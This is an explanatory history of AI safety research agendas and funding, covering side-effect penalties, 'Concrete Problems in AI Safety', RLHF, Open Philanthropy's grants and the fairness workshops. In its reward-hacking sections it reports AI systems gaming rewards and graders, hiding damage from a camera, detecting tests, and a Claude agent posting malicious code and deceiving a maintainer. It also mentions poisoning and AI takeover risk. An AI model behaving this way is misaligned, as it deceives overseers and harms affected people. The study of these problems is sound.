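The robot picks the plan with the highest score, shown in bold. If λ is below 0.5, it breaks the vase, and if λ is above 8, it doesn't move the box. The designer wants a value in between, but in a real building nobody knows the size of every possible disturbance, so the useful range is hard to find.

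Even with a good weight, the penalty can give the robot a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Suppose λ is 1 and the robot measures disturbance by comparing the room with how it looked at the start. A colleague is about to come in and move a chair, which would add 3 units of disturbance. If the robot goes round the vase and lets her in, it scores 8 − 1 − 3 = 4. If it also holds the door shut until she gives up, losing one point for the time this takes, it scores 7 − 1 = 6.

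It is better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The colleague would have moved the chair anyway, so letting her in carries no penalty and the score returns to 7. Keeping her out now counts as a disturbance of 3 units, and that plan scores only 3. But standing still is not always harmless. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that is already carrying something heavy.

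The penalty for side effects can also lead to reward hacking, because the robot can exploit the way it measures disturbance. If it counts only what its camera can see, it might break the vase and sweep the pieces under a rug, losing one point of reward for the extra time. That leaves a reward of 9 and a visible disturbance of 1, for a score of 8, which beats the 7 for going round the vase. Raising λ does not help, because the camera detects the same amount of disturbance under both plans.

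Another proposal was to penalise the power to cause change, so that the robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Empowerment, an existing measure of such power, is how much information an agent's choices can convey about what happens next. By this measure, a button that cuts electricity to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the agent can only press it or not. The penalty could also lead a robot to smash a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later. Amodei and colleagues regarded all these ideas as preliminary and wrote that none would replace careful testing.

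### Why researchers could start at once

The five problems were do-able in Fujimura's sense for a much larger group than MIRI's had been. Many machine-learning laboratories already trained agents on Atari games and simple simulations, such as balancing a pole on a cart, so they could run the first experiments with their existing equipment and staff. Each experiment also had an obvious next step. A researcher whose agent learned to balance the pole with most of the rewards hidden could try the same approach on Atari and then on a real robot. A result at any stage could be published as an ordinary machine-learning paper.

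Amodei and colleagues explicitly chose their problems partly for tractability, wanting ones "ready for experimentation today". The timing is consistent with this, since deep reinforcement learning, which combines neural networks with learning from reward, had only recently had its first big successes. MIRI's second agenda, also from 2016, contained several of the same problems. Groups with different backgrounds thus converged once suitable systems existed, as one would expect if tractability shaped the lists. But they did not converge independently, as Amodei and colleagues thanked Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's project, for helpful discussions.

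The authors' training affected the details of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Its discussion of scalable oversight drew heavily on an informal essay by one author, and its example of an overconfident speech recogniser came from systems that some of the authors had built. But they were not simply continuing what they knew, since Christiano had worked on MIRI's logical problems only a few years earlier.

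There is less evidence that money determined the list of problems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was not a response to a funder's call, and the Future of Life Institute's grant supported only one author. Google employed three of them, and they thanked the Google Brain team for encouraging them to publish. The company also got good publicity, and Amodei recalled headlines about Google becoming practical about AI worries. Neither the paper nor Amodei's interview suggests that managers chose the problems.

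### What the list left out

Amodei and colleagues named privacy, fairness, security, deliberate misuse, transparency and economic policy as subjects they would not cover, whereas the drafters of the Puerto Rico priorities seem never to have considered discrimination by software. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on all six subjects but were discussing "another class of problem", and they did not argue that accidents mattered more. Amodei later said he was also interested in fairness and the economic effects of AI, and that researchers had to specialise.

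AI safety and AI ethics were hard to keep apart. One of the incidents that drew Amodei to safety was Google's photo software labelling Black people as gorillas. He attributed the error to distributional shift, because the training data had contained mostly white people, and said the software should have detected that the input was unfamiliar. This is a reasonable technical diagnosis, but it doesn't address the organisational questions of why the company had collected such data and released the product without noticing the problem.

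Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argued this point by matching three of the five problems with real cases. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. The crash resembles a known technical problem in which the human supervisor is absent. But Uber's managers already had a way to review how operators behaved and rarely used it. US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car but had come to rely on it too much.

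Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson cancer adviser, on which a Texas hospital had spent $62 million. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patients' records, so they used medical guidelines and published studies instead. The system's advice was often too general to help, and it could not adapt when evidence from very few patients led to a new drug treatment for some lung cancers. No doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient before the programme closed.

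Raji and Dobbe concluded that lists of technical problems neglect engineering practice, the interests of people outside the company, and differences in power. They add that building a system can itself cause harm, for example when companies underpay people to label disturbing images. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) likewise argues that people mistake AI safety for the reliability of a model. Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to support their argument, so the cases cannot show how often organisations are to blame. But the accident investigators had no stake in the argument, and they found that safeguards of the kind machine-learning researchers propose were in place and failed because of how people used them. Their findings are a serious objection to treating the five problems as a full account of safety, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did not claim to give one.

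### Was it only reliability research?

Another objection is that the paper gave a new name to ordinary research on reliable software. Olah, a co-author, acknowledged that the machine-learning community had already thought "quite a bit" about most of the problems. Safe exploration already had a sizeable literature, and many of the tools proposed for distributional shift came from statistics and econometrics.

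Later growth in safety publications is also weaker evidence of the agenda's influence than it might seem. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped papers by their citations and found eight clusters, totaling 15,197 papers, that contained a lot of safety research. Work on robustness, or how well systems cope with attacks and unusual conditions, began growing rapidly around 2017. But 4,406 of the 6,154 papers in the robustness clusters belonged to a single cluster, almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a system. That line of research began with papers published in 2014 and 2015. Amodei and colleagues mentioned adversarial examples but did not make them one of the five problems.

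"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that familiar methods might not carry over to more capable systems. Many techniques for safe exploration had never been tried with deep neural networks, and there was little earlier work on side effects or reward hacking. Agents were also acting with more freedom in more complicated settings, where they could do more damage and had more ways to earn reward without doing the intended task. Amodei and colleagues argued that bad objectives had common causes that researchers could study, even though each one could be treated as a single designer's mistake.

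The objection is therefore fair for safe exploration and distributional shift but much weaker for side effects and reward hacking. Scalable oversight falls in between, because researchers had already trained simple systems on human judgements.

### Learning from human preferences

Amodei and colleagues had suggested training one model to predict reward from a small sample of judgements, then using its predictions to train an agent, and they proposed Atari games as a test. A year later Amodei and Christiano tried something very similar with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The agent never received the game's score.

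A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. It gave each moment of a clip a reward and added the rewards up. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is

P = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If two clips have reward totals of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is about 0.73. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. If people often choose the second clip instead, training adjusts the rewards until the prediction improves. Meanwhile, the agent practises using rewards from the model, and people compare new clips as the agent's behaviour changes.

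With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents did almost as well as conventionally trained ones on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons per game, they did well on some of the seven Atari games tested but could not get past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because the short clips of it were confusing. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. People could recognise a good backflip even though there was no obvious formula for one. The agents needed feedback on less than 1 per cent of what they did, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

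They also ran into reward hacking. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of what winning meant. To remedy this, they kept asking for comparisons throughout training.

Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach to learning from preferences as a group that had published in 2012. Their main contribution was to make it work with deep learning on much harder tasks. The 2016 agenda gave researchers a reason to adopt the method and brought together some of those who did.

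Developers later applied the approach to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became an ordinary part of making chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2022. Amodei and colleagues had expected wider uses, writing that progress on this kind of oversight would probably be "useful for reinforcement learning, independent of its relevance to safety". This wider usefulness helps explain why the method spread so far, since companies needed it to make products people liked. It also means the method would have done poorly on MIRI's test of whether a result helps alignment in particular. The method's popularity is good evidence that researchers could make progress on scalable oversight, but weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem.

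### A second list in 2021

Schulman and Steinhardt helped to write a successor five years later. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, organised the field into four areas:

- **Robustness:** coping with attacks and with rare or extreme events.
- **Monitoring:** detecting misuse, hidden flaws and abilities that nobody expected a model to have.
- **Alignment:** giving models goals that reflect human values, and getting them to pursue those goals safely.
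- **Systemic safety:** using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions.

Most of the 2016 problems reappeared under other headings. Distributional shift became part of robustness, and side effects and reward hacking, now called "proxy gaming", came under alignment. Safe exploration no longer had its own heading.

The additions partly reflect a change in technology. The large language model GPT-3 had learned some arithmetic without anyone setting out to teach it, so developers could no longer assume that they knew what a new model could do. Hendrycks and colleagues also added deliberate misuse, which the earlier list had set aside. They worried that people would use AI for cyberattacks, manipulation or research on new weapons. They also worried that outsiders could plant a hidden trigger in a model by posting a few doctored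 images or sentences online for it to learn from.

Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote more about companies. They feared that competition would put AI developers under pressure similar to Boeing's, which had cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors. Two crashes killed 346 people. But they wrote mainly for technical researchers and proposed technical projects. They called policy and governance integral to safe deployment but did not set out an agenda for either, so their list addresses only part of Raji and Dobbe's complaint.

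They also saw a weakness in training models to win human approval. A model might learn to deceive people because deception earned better ratings. They compared this to Volkswagen, which built cars to cheat emissions tests.

### Reward hacking ten years on

Reward hacking has grown from a curiosity into a routine concern for AI developers. In December 2016 OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent that was meant to win a boat race but scored more points while going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

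The later cases involve products. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, October 2026) cites developers' own reports as showing that recent leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, hack their rewards. It also cites a June 2025 report by the evaluation group METR as evidence that the hacks have become more varied and sophisticated, and notes that some have caused real incidents.

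Another program can watch for cheating and penalise it, but this monitor makes mistakes, and a model may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses, as the robot in the earlier example learned to use the rug. Hu and colleagues tried confining what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they removed after training. This also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed, though they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

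Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly. The boat hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A reward-seeking model might behave well in a test because it expects a grader to catch it cheating, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do without a grader. Amodei and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty. In 2016 they suggested planting a tempting loophole and watching whether the system used it, but they warned that a sufficiently capable agent might see through the trap.

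Christiano now thinks the problem is urgent. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Hinton described training on human feedback as a temporary measure, because it rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software site and then used a false identity to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said AI systems can detect when they are being tested and adjust to what they predict the evaluator wants.

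Christiano told the audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. These figures are one expert's judgement, and no experiment could confirm them directly. The evidence that models game their grading is much stronger than any estimate of where that will lead. But Christiano was an insider who had helped invent the training method he was criticising and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In an interview the following week (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said he expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for only the next few generations of models.

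## How Open Philanthropy decided which safety research to fund

Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its staff chose causes and recommended grants, and Good Ventures supplied most of the money. In 2015 it contributed to the Future of Life Institute's grant competition. The next year it published a detailed review of MIRI. Four of the people who helped judge MIRI's mathematics for the review had just written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an agenda that relied on methods quite different from MIRI's.

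### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later led Open Philanthropy, doubted for years that MIRI was worth supporting. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalls that he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's arguments, so he looked at who endorsed them and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments but hadn't bothered to state them.

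In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. He guessed that its case for AI risk had missed the counterargument that people might build AI as a tool, which works out an answer and shows it to someone, rather than as an agent, which acts on the answer itself.

After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks of AI, or afraid of seeming unserious, but had no specific reasons for dismissing them. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed with the book's central worry, and none of its critics used the distinction between tools and agents. Open Philanthropy paused its investigation to wait for the Puerto Rico conference, which convinced Karnofsky that the experts had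 no hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had thought about the subject more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

He wrote this account afterwards, but earlier documents support it. The 2012 critique records his doubts, and in June 2014 he wrote that researchers were probably neglecting a problem they could do something useful about.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

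Open Philanthropy compared causes by their importance, how little money they already attracted, and how much extra funding would help. In May 2016 Karnofsky used these criteria to argue for making AI a major priority that year. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. He thought a global catastrophe caused by an accident with such a system was unlikely, but serious enough to justify preparing for it. People might also misuse the technology.

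He gave lower priority to the effects of automation on jobs and inequality because they would probably develop gradually, were less likely to be catastrophic for the whole world, and already received more attention. The criteria therefore favoured the traditional concerns of AI safety over some that now belong to AI ethics.

In 2015 Karnofsky wondered whether AI safety remained neglected, since Elon Musk's gift and the attention to Bostrom's book might mean that others would now pay for the work. Open Philanthropy hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field, and by 2016 Karnofsky thought there was still far too little research on the risks.

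Tractability had been his main reservation. If transformative AI was many decades away, its developers would probably use very different methods, and early technical work would be wasted. He became more optimistic partly because he now thought it might come within 20 years, which would give current work a better chance of applying. This argument already favoured research on existing machine-learning methods before Open Philanthropy had reviewed any of MIRI's papers.

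Conversations about particular technical problems also changed his mind. His main advisers on AI in 2015 were Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had joined him for the 2013 discussion with MIRI. GiveWell published five research areas that they had highlighted:

- learning people's values instead of programming them by hand;
- recognising when a prediction may be badly wrong;
- making a system's decisions easier to understand;
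- coping with changes in context;
- improving user interfaces.

Several staff members had ties to the older safety groups. Dewey, who became the programme officer for AI, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and been a research associate at MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, was a research analyst at GiveWell.

Karnofsky worried that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber". In early 2016 he and his colleagues requested conversations with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics. They had held 25 of these conversations by the time he wrote. Most researchers seemed supportive but had not thought much about the risks, and a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

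### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI was hard to assess because it worked outside universities and its research did not fit neatly into any academic field. Open Philanthropy reviewed five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered especially noteworthy. All five belonged to MIRI's older agenda, on the mathematics of ideal reasoning.

At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured papers by newer staff, to better show what another new employee might contribute. This also avoided older papers on which MIRI might have worked with Paul Christiano, now a reviewer. The other technical advisers were Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

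| Result | Who assessed it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper on programs that reason about programs like themselves | Two advisers and one outsider | Technically impressive |
| Unfinished paper on approximating difficult calculations | Two advisers and two outsiders | Very mixed |
| Paper on assigning probabilities to logical statements | Two advisers and two outsiders | Not an important result |
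| Paper on learning when feedback may be delayed indefinitely | Two advisers and two outsiders | Not an important result |
| "Logical induction", then unpublished | Christiano and Dewey, after a presentation | Uncertain until MIRI wrote it up |

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. He, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, the programme officer who led the investigation, then met the advisers for a day.

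The first of their two conclusions was that MIRI had made limited progress. The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the paper on programs that reason about each other. Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Because the selection favoured newer staff, this comparison is a better guide to what MIRI would have gained by hiring than to what its most experienced researchers could do.

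Open Philanthropy also tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research it might support. The advisers generally did not think it crucial to solve MIRI's research problems. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. But some thought a version of it could be very valuable. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

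Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers.

### Why MIRI still received $500,000

Open Philanthropy was unsure of its verdict. If it had underestimated the research, its support could be very valuable, because traditional funders were unlikely to pay for something so unusual. It also thought MIRI increased the number of people working on AI risk and was well suited to looking for ways standard approaches might fail. MIRI's second agenda, on machine learning, might turn out better than the first, but there was too little work on it to review.

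Some of the money Open Philanthropy gave MIRI was for past services. MIRI had written at length about giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when very few others did. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review.

Open Philanthropy thought it could have justified giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose the amount partly to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. Besides its doubts about the research, it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. It was also concerned that only one staff member, the recently hired Jessica Taylor, had much practical experience of machine learning.

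Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right about the reason, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research, since good research would have received them too. But anyone doing poor research could make the same prediction, so the fact that it came true is not evidence that the work was good.

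In its reply, MIRI (2016) said it had made its predictions with low confidence and that the criticisms were mostly reasonable. It disagreed about the two papers that reviewers had considered unimportant, saying they had led directly to logical induction. MIRI suggested it might have explained the papers badly, or that their importance was hard to see from the papers alone.

### Advisers with their own agenda

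Open Philanthropy disclosed its connection with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". When the paper came out in June 2016, Karnofsky wrote that four of its authors were "friends and technical advisors" and recommended it as a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. In its account of the MIRI review, Open Philanthropy explained how it had dealt with Christiano's earlier collaboration with MIRI, but did not mention that the advisers had published an agenda of their own.

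MIRI called the paper "a very promising new AI safety research agenda" in its newsletter. But each group wanted funders to support its own approach, and people who had just argued for starting with experiments were unlikely to be neutral about a programme that started with theory.

Open Philanthropy appears to have steered AI safety towards machine learning. It complained about MIRI's lack of experience in the subject and wrote that good results from the machine-learning agenda would be one possible reason to renew its support for MIRI after two years. It later compiled example topics for its AI fellowships with help from advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford. Many of the topics concerned learning what people want, making systems reliable, or understanding how they work internally. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that the papers it cited over-represented deep learning and authors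 its staff had talked to.

However, the advisers seem to have influenced the funder first, although the dates alone might suggest the reverse. GiveWell credited the list of five areas in its 2015 report to Amodei and Steinhardt. Two of those areas, on unreliable predictions and changes in context, reappeared in "Concrete Problems" under distributional shift. In May 2016, Karnofsky, who was working with his advisers to identify the most important technical problems, also mentioned systems that tamper with their rewards and systems whose actions have excessively wide effects. "Concrete Problems" included both a month later. MIRI had announced its machine-learning agenda before it received the grant.

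There is also good evidence that few other people were qualified to judge, since Open Philanthropy struggled to find a reviewer with the right background for the paper on programs that reason about each other. The outside reviewers were mostly unimpressed too, so the low opinion of MIRI's progress did not depend on the four advisers. But Open Philanthropy commissioned those reviews to help it assess progress, and relied on its staff and advisers to judge whether the agenda was relevant to AI risk. The advisers' own preferences were most likely to matter in judging relevance.

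The shortage of experts explains why Open Philanthropy consulted these four people, but their preferences may still have had an effect. Their opinions differed, and the most favourable came from the adviser who had worked with MIRI. A separate outside review of the agenda's relevance would have made the second conclusion more convincing.

### Larger grants despite continuing doubts

Open Philanthropy had expected to wait two years before reassessing MIRI in depth. It gave much more after one.

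| Grant for general support | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | about $1,326,000 |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | about $3,852,000 |

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for increasing its funding for MIRI in 2017. First, it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. It had not previously found a comparable researcher who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Second, it had made several more grants for work on AI risk, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

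Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after considering its advisers' opinions together, but the new review strengthened the case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Under an approach Karnofsky called "hits-based giving", a funder can support a project it thinks will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. This meant that Open Philanthropy did not have to decide whether its advisers or the new reviewer was right.

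The later increases are harder to explain from what Open Philanthropy published. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) says that staff saw the basic pros and cons much as before. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The committee's job was to support organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant.

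The 2019 grant added to the 2017 one, and if MIRI received both in equal yearly instalments, together they came to about $2.6 million a year, well above the level Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016. In 2020 MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60 per cent of its budget for the next two years. About $1.46 million of the new grant was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. According to MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020), Open Philanthropy then ended its partnership with Delo, and other funders provided the money.

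Open Philanthropy became MIRI's largest donor while remaining sceptical of its research, so the sums do not support the idea that it denied funding to MIRI's approach in favour of machine learning. The sums also do not show that MIRI had won the argument, since by 2020 MIRI was keeping some of its newer work private and outsiders could see less of its research than in 2016.

### The OpenAI grant

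In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. The commitment was 60 times Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI and more than four times the total for the Future of Life Institute's 37 grants. Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, worked at OpenAI.

The grant had a different purpose from the others. Karnofsky later explained that it came with a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years, so that Open Philanthropy could help govern the company early on. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) distinguished the risk that AI systems will not do what people want from risks from how influential actors respond to advanced AI. The board seat was a way to work on the second kind of risk, and gave Open Philanthropy at most indirect influence over research topics.

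It is unclear how much the seat achieved. A participant in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* pointed out that it is hard to establish what any board member has changed. Some critics believe that OpenAI has done more harm than good and blame Open Philanthropy for helping it. Testing that charge would require knowing what OpenAI would have done without the money.

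The public record of personal ties may also be inconsistent between grant pages from before and after Open Philanthropy changed its policy on disclosing relationships. *Open Philanthropy Project*, Naik's index of his own writing about the foundation, lists an August 2017 comment on the change.

### A call for proposals with 21 topics

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects, offering up to $750,000 each over up to two years. In February 2025 it made a much larger call, planning to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in five months. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 topics in five groups, and marked the topics staff most wanted to fund and those for which they would set a high bar.

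| Group | Topics | Favourites | High bar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Testing whether AI systems could work together to escape human control |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Finding out when a model pretends to share its developers' aims |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of behaviour too rare to find by testing |
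| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Entirely new ways to align superintelligent systems |

Every project had to study large language models or produce insights that could plausibly apply to them. The list included one form of reward hacking, a problem from "Concrete Problems", in which models trick the people who rate them. MIRI's mathematical agenda was not on the list, and the closest topics to it were probably the two alternative approaches (conceptual research on the risks and new ideas for aligning superintelligence), both of which had to meet the high bar.

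The staff set this high bar even though they thought it quite possible that none of the existing approaches would work for superintelligent systems. They did not explain the bar, but one possible reason is that Open Philanthropy had found it very hard to judge the quality of this kind of research when it reviewed MIRI. Experiments on existing models are easier to judge, so a funder that prefers work its staff can evaluate may favour them even when they are not the most important research.

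The staff also wrote that the topics were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and were not meant to be the most important ones. This is unusually direct evidence that the training of the people who assessed proposals influenced an agenda.

The 2025 call also avoided some of the difficulties of the Future of Life Institute's competition ten years earlier. Applicants began with a 300-word summary and could expect a reply within two weeks. They could ask for $50,000 to $5 million and spend the money on computing, which the earlier competition had restricted. But the limit on overheads was tighter, at 10 per cent of direct costs compared with 15 per cent of the grant in the earlier competition.

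### What the list of grants leaves out

Open Philanthropy published unusually detailed explanations of some grants, and its records show who received money, how much and when. This evidence can rule out some claims about how its funding influenced research. For instance, the 2025 call for proposals could not have created research on hidden triggers in language models, because the staff cited earlier work on the subject, but it may have drawn more people into it.

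The records do not include rejected applications, so outsiders cannot calculate how often proposals on different topics succeeded. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and makes 100 grants, 80 of them for work on language models. If 800 of the applications were about language models, the success rate was 10 per cent both for that topic and for everything else. If 500 were about language models, the rates were 16 per cent for that topic and 4 per cent for everything else. The published grants would look the same in both cases, but only the second suggests a preference.

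Even a complete list of rejections would miss the people who never applied. In 2025 Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants with more than one possible topic to avoid those with a high bar. Someone who followed this advice might have switched to an experiment on language models without submitting their first idea. Applicants also had more reason to pay attention to Open Philanthropy's preferences after the FTX Future Fund, another large source of money, collapsed in 2022. Interviews with researchers, or their unsuccessful drafts, would be better evidence of this kind of influence than the grants.

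### Coefficient Giving

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. It wanted to advise more donors besides Tuna and Moskovitz, and turned its programmes into funds that others could contribute to. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025 up to that point. It kept its three criteria for choosing causes. More donors could support a wider range of research, but the range may not change much if they all rely on the same staff to choose grants.

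The announcement included a claim to have "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", beginning in 2015. This is too generous for the first years, because MIRI had existed since 2000 and Musk's gift paid for most of the 2015 competition. It is more plausible for the years that followed, when funding was steady and much larger.

Moskovitz also continued to support MIRI after it turned from mathematics to policy. He gave it $10 million in early 2026, 20 times the amount of the 2016 grant, and MIRI thanked him by name.

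## The fairness workshops and the FAccT conference, 2014 to 2026

On 12 December 2014, researchers held a one-day workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, in Montreal. MIRI published its mathematical agenda the same month. The workshop's organisers worried that programs used in hiring, healthcare or policing might treat some groups of people worse than others. The workshop became annual, and in 2018 it led to a separate conference, later renamed FAccT, which is now one of the two largest in AI ethics.

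### What the organisers asked

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at IBM, and Solon Barocas, a Princeton researcher with a doctorate in media, culture and communication, organised the first workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, at NeurIPS. Earlier that year, President Obama had ordered a 90-day review of "big data". The resulting report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody meant them to, and recommended more technical expertise to prevent this. In their abstract, Hardt and Barocas presented the workshop as a response to that recommendation and described the issues partly as "problems that can lend themselves to novel computational solutions".

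Their questions were mostly technical. They asked how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, could stay accurate without discriminating, and which formal properties would count as fairness. They also asked how to design classifiers that people could interpret, whether a classifier would still work once the public knew which signals it relied on, and how to test an existing one for compliance with a policy.

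The subject was new to most of the field. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil attended the workshop and described it on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). As far as she knew, nobody had been paying attention to these questions when she left her job in 2011 to study them. Wallach, one of the speakers, said in *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences* that she was a machine-learning researcher by training but that her recent work was no longer traditional machine learning.

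Hanna Wallach and six others organised the second workshop, in Lille in July 2015. All were computer scientists except Barocas. Their call for papers, *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), again began with accuracy and formal definitions of fairness. It also raised the practical dilemma that checking a program for racial bias requires knowing the race of the people it assesses, but there are good reasons to limit the collection of such information. Its last question was what ethical obligations machine-learning researchers have when their models affect real people.

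By 2016 the organisers were openly unsure about their own approach. In the call for the *3rd Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they asked whether legal definitions of fairness were sufficient, who decides what counts as fair once fairness becomes a goal for a program, and whether it was dangerous to turn questions of fairness into computational problems. But they still wanted answers that used "computationally rigorous methods". In 2018 the organisers of the workshop, by then known as FAT/ML, repeated the question about danger and also asked how different definitions of fairness trade off against each other.

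### Discrimination law and "Fairness Through Awareness"

The workshops drew on the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission detects disparate impact with a rule of thumb called the 80 per cent rule. If an employer hires 50 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, which is below the 80 per cent threshold and so is evidence of disparate impact. Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst had examined how this law applies to data mining. Selbst later became one of the best-known critics of formal work on fairness.

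The field's other source was theoretical computer science. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) started from a newspaper report about a credit card company that used a tracking network to sort visitors to its website into 66 groups, such as "White Picket Fences", and showed them different cards. Such a system might illegally steer members of minorities towards worse offers.

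Dwork and her colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, IBM and the University of Toronto, proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Someone first has to supply a measure of distance, d(x, y), between any two people x and y. It is 0 if they are alike for the purpose at hand and 1 if they are completely different. The classifier gives each person a probability of each outcome, and the difference between two people's probabilities may not exceed the distance between them:

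D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

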